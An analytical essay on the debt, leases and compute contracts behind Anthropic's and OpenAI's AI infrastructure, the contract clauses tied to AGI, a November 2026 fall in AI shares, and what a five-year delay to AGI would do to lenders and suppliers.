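Neither figure is a reliable estimate even of the chance of default. Epoch AI points out that the A2 lenders have both Broadcom's support and an earlier claim on the money, so the gap combines the value of the two. The gap also includes whatever the junior lenders charge for taking a risk they can't easily sell or measure. The headline rates may understate the gap, because the junior notes sold at a discount of one or two cents on the dollar, according to The Paypers.

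Getting from a default to AGI requires more information that the yields don't contain:

chance of default = *p* × (chance of default with AGI) + (1 − *p*) × (chance of default without it),

where *p* is the chance of AGI during the loan. Suppose Anthropic has a 5% chance of defaulting even if AGI comes, perhaps because a rival builds it first. A 10% overall chance of default then fits a lender who puts *p* at 6% and the chance of default without AGI at about 10%. It fits equally well with a lender who puts *p* at 68% and the chance of default without AGI at about 21%. Both lenders would charge the same interest.

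### Ten-year leases and 90-day exits

Epoch AI identified another $15.2 billion of debt for five data centres to house the chips, with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Developers build the data centres and rent them to Fluidstack, a data-centre firm that supplies Anthropic. At one site, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf has to complete the buildings, which Fluidstack then rents for at least ten years. Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. The lenders still charge 7.75% interest, which Epoch AI attributes partly to possible construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

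The building lease is twice as long as the chip lease. If Anthropic returned its chips after five years and didn't replace them, Fluidstack could owe five more years of rent on an empty building.

Anthropic's largest cloud contracts are take-or-pay and run for seven to ten years, so Anthropic bears most of the risk of weak demand. But the suppliers can fail too. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in total commitments is subject to termination rights or to conditions that a supplier has yet to meet, such as obtaining finance or permits. Nearly all of that money is due after September 2027. If lenders lose confidence in AI, Anthropic will no longer owe some of it, but will also lose the capacity it was meant to buy.

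Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, works very differently. Under the original terms from May 2026, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company could leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months. CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic* quotes Musk as saying "the short term was our request", because SpaceX might need the capacity back. He described the initial period as 180 days, roughly the three months plus the notice.

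The two companies have since made the deal larger and somewhat firmer:

| | Terms in June 2026 | Terms in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total if it runs to the end | $44–46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| First date for giving notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one contract, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice | 90 days | 90 days |

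The June figures come from *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compared the two companies' filings. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) confirms that Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November kept the October terms. If Anthropic gave notice as early as it could, both contracts would be over by about the end of June 2027. Anthropic would pay at most around $22 billion from the start of December until then, less than a fifth of the headline total.

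An unconfirmed summary of an analyst meeting, circulated on 11 November, suggested that the deal would end by mid-2027. But a week later Musk said that Anthropic was "extremely likely" to keep renting and would probably want another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). His prediction does not commit Anthropic to anything, and he was describing his own company's prospects.

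Anthropic pays a higher price for short-term compute, of which it bought $5 billion in the third quarter, so that it is free to leave. If demand fell, SpaceX would bear most of the loss. A single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. SpaceX told the American securities regulator in June that it could "easily" redeploy the capacity to other customers because compute was scarce. That claim is fair during a shortage, but Anthropic is most likely to leave when compute is plentiful and new customers are hard to find.

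### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI has gone further ahead of its revenue than Anthropic. In a podcast in November 2025, the investor Brad Gerstner asked Sam Altman how a company with $13 billion of revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. Futurism's *OpenAI Massively Cuts Spending Plan as Reality Closes in* quotes Altman's answer: "If you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer". Three months later OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030. The figure has since risen again:

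| Date | Amount | What it covers | Multiple of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Announced commitments | Over 100 |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Target for compute by 2030 | 46 |
| July 2026 | About $856 billion | Expected spending on compute and infrastructure, 2026–2030 | 24 |
| December 2026 | About $750 billion | Commitments to the end of the decade | 15 |

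The July figure comes from a presentation for a computing deal. Stan (2026) compares that figure with the February target in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, and notes that part of the rise may come from adding infrastructure to the total. The December figure appears in *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times.

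A company can't normally halve a fixed commitment by giving investors a new target, so much of the $1.4 trillion was probably only planned. It is harder to tell how much of the present total is fixed. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a small newsletter's tally, counts $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts. For $688 billion of that, neither OpenAI nor its suppliers have disclosed whether OpenAI can cancel.

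Under OpenAI's July plan, revenue would rise roughly 77% a year, from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, but the company would still spend $278 billion more cash than it took in. If revenue followed the same path a year late, OpenAI would collect $314 billion less by the end of 2030. With no change in costs, the cash shortfall would more than double to $592 billion. Some costs would fall with revenue, but OpenAI would still need far more than the $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September.

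OpenAI's suppliers share this risk. All $300 billion listed for Oracle in the newsletter's tally comes from OpenAI, so Oracle could have to find other customers for a very large amount of capacity. Nvidia considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion for OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio, then cut its initial commitment to less than $120 billion (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*). The smaller guarantee covers a first phase of 4.25 of the planned 8 gigawatts (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*). Building in phases limits what Nvidia can lose before it learns more about OpenAI's revenue.

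### Contracts that name AGI

For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave both companies a direct financial interest in when AGI arrived. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end with AGI, so Microsoft stood to gain from a late date and OpenAI from an early one. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the terms through the companies' own statements and press reports:

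- In 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Its charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.
- According to a report in December 2024, a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to earn its earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in total.
- From October 2025, OpenAI could declare AGI but an independent panel of experts had to verify it. Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted until then. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel agreed or in 2030, whichever came first.
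- In April 2026, the companies removed the link to AGI.

Microsoft (2026) announced the current terms on 27 April, and they don't require anyone to decide whether AGI exists. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

Each earlier test would have created a different problem. Under the charter's loose definition, OpenAI could have gained by announcing AGI as soon as the claim was plausible. The profit test made that harder, but it measured commercial success as much as capability, so a highly capable system with weak sales could have failed. The expert panel took the final decision away from OpenAI, though OpenAI still chose when to ask. The change came just in time to avoid a dispute. OpenAI's president said in September that he thought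 the company had reached AGI, and under the October 2025 terms a formal declaration would have put Microsoft's exclusive rights at stake.

Amazon's investment in OpenAI may include a different kind of AGI condition. In February, while the companies were still negotiating, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) cited a report that Amazon would pay $15 billion upfront and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock-market listing. In its final announcement, Amazon said only that the $35 billion would follow "when certain conditions are met".

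GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* gives more detail from Amazon's filings. Amazon can buy the remaining shares at any time, but must buy them if OpenAI files for a listing or reaches a milestone not disclosed in the public filing. The obligation expires at the end of 2028, or earlier if the companies' collaboration agreement ends. Altman said that OpenAI was "not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". That rules out a clause like Microsoft's, but the milestone could still be AGI, because reaching it would trigger a purchase rather than end the deal. The filing also doesn't specify who decides whether OpenAI has reached the milestone.

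If the milestone is AGI, the money is badly timed for OpenAI, which could easily raise $35 billion if it had just built AGI but might not get the money if AGI is late and it needs it. The listing is another route to the money, but investors are less willing to buy shares in a listing when AI is disappointing them. OpenAI would have a strong reason to declare the milestone met before the end of 2028, and Amazon would have a reason to dispute that if the shares were by then worth less than the agreed price.

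### The fall in AI shares in November

Investors had a small test of these arrangements in November 2026. Technology shares had started to fall soon after the Nasdaq's record on 6 October. On 5 November, after the Democrats won the midterm elections, Nvidia fell 9%, AMD 15% and CoreWeave 12% during the day, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Investors feared that the new Congress would slow data-centre construction. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the American data-centre capacity due in 2028. The S&P 500 lost 4.4%, and *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) also links the fall to votes for limits on data centres.

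Selling grew heavier in the second half of November, and investors worried more about debt. On 25 November the Nasdaq-100 was briefly 20% below its October record, and an index of chip companies was 43% below its June peak. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) attributes the fall to worries about borrowing and the return on AI spending, and to the elections, proposed tariffs and rising inflation. The yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 reached almost 18%. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that the cost of insuring against default hit records for Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave.

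Anthropic's shares soon recovered, from 11% below their offer price to 45% above it by 3 December. The next day, news that OpenAI's revenue had stalled contributed to another sell-off, in which South Korea's main index fell 5.2%, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*.

None of these explanations involves a later date for AGI. Many forecasters had shortened their AGI timelines that autumn, after METR's study of Anthropic. An investor could have been right about AGI and still lost a third of their investment in a few months, or been unable to refinance.

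The fall also qualifies Epoch AI's conclusion in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. The $63 billion deal in October supports it for a borrower backed by Broadcom. Musk wrote in the same week that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" money for companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. He exaggerated, but few specialist data-centre firms could borrow at 18% and make a profit.

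### If AGI comes five years late

Suppose a company opens a data centre at the start of 2029, expecting AGI that year, and AGI arrives in 2034. Using the cost shares from Carpinelli and colleagues, the data centre would look roughly like this when AGI came:

| Part | Share of original cost | Condition in 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 67% | The five-year lease is over, and a year of accounting life remains |
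| Electrical systems and cooling | 20% | Usable for years, though new chips may need changes |
| Building and land | 8% | Most of the value remains |

The power connection could be worth more than it cost if the queues for new supply are still long. But somebody has to buy a second set of servers to profit from AGI.

If ordinary AI revenue has covered the lease, the delay costs the chip lenders nothing, because they are fully repaid before AGI arrives. Shareholders who paid for expected profits from AGI do worse, since they must wait at least five more years and may own a smaller share by then. The AI company can lease new chips, and its record of paying for the old ones should help it borrow.

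If ordinary revenue falls short, the AI company would probably first use up its cash, sell more shares and cancel what contracts it can. Its shareholders and suppliers like SpaceX would lose money at this stage. If the company still defaults, the junior chip lenders could lose everything. Broadcom would have to cover the senior lenders, and Google might have to take over rent on the buildings.

A take-or-pay contract is worth much less at that point, because the cloud company is owed money by a customer that can't pay. Google would lose as Anthropic's supplier, as its shareholder and as a backer of the rent. It could probably absorb the loss, though, and use the empty capacity itself.

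A specialist data-centre firm has less protection. If it borrowed for five years at 8.5%, it would pay about $25 million a year for every $100 million of chips. At 18% it would pay $32 million, while a glut pushed down the rents it charges. The firm could fail even if its buildings were sound, and a cloud company could then buy the buildings cheaply and install new chips in time for AGI.

### Chips and fibre-optic cable

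Optimists often compare this outcome to the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s. Telecommunications companies laid far more cable than customers needed, and several of the largest, including Global Crossing and WorldCom, went bankrupt in 2002. Later owners bought their cables cheaply and upgraded the equipment at the ends to send much more data through them.

The comparison fits the buildings and power connections fairly well, but they are the smaller part of the spending. A cable with an assumed life of 25 years would have 80% of its life left after a five-year delay. On the cost shares above, and assuming that servers last six years and everything else lasts 20, a data centre would keep only about a third of its original value after the same delay, with most of the loss coming from the servers. If rents on old chips fell by 30% a year, the chips would earn about a sixth of their original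 rent by the time AGI came.

The comparison with telecommunications cables works better if the delay is shorter. If AGI came two years late, the same chips would still earn about half their original rent and have up to four years of use left. Someone who bought them from a bankrupt owner could then run AGI on them, much as later telecommunications companies used the cables.
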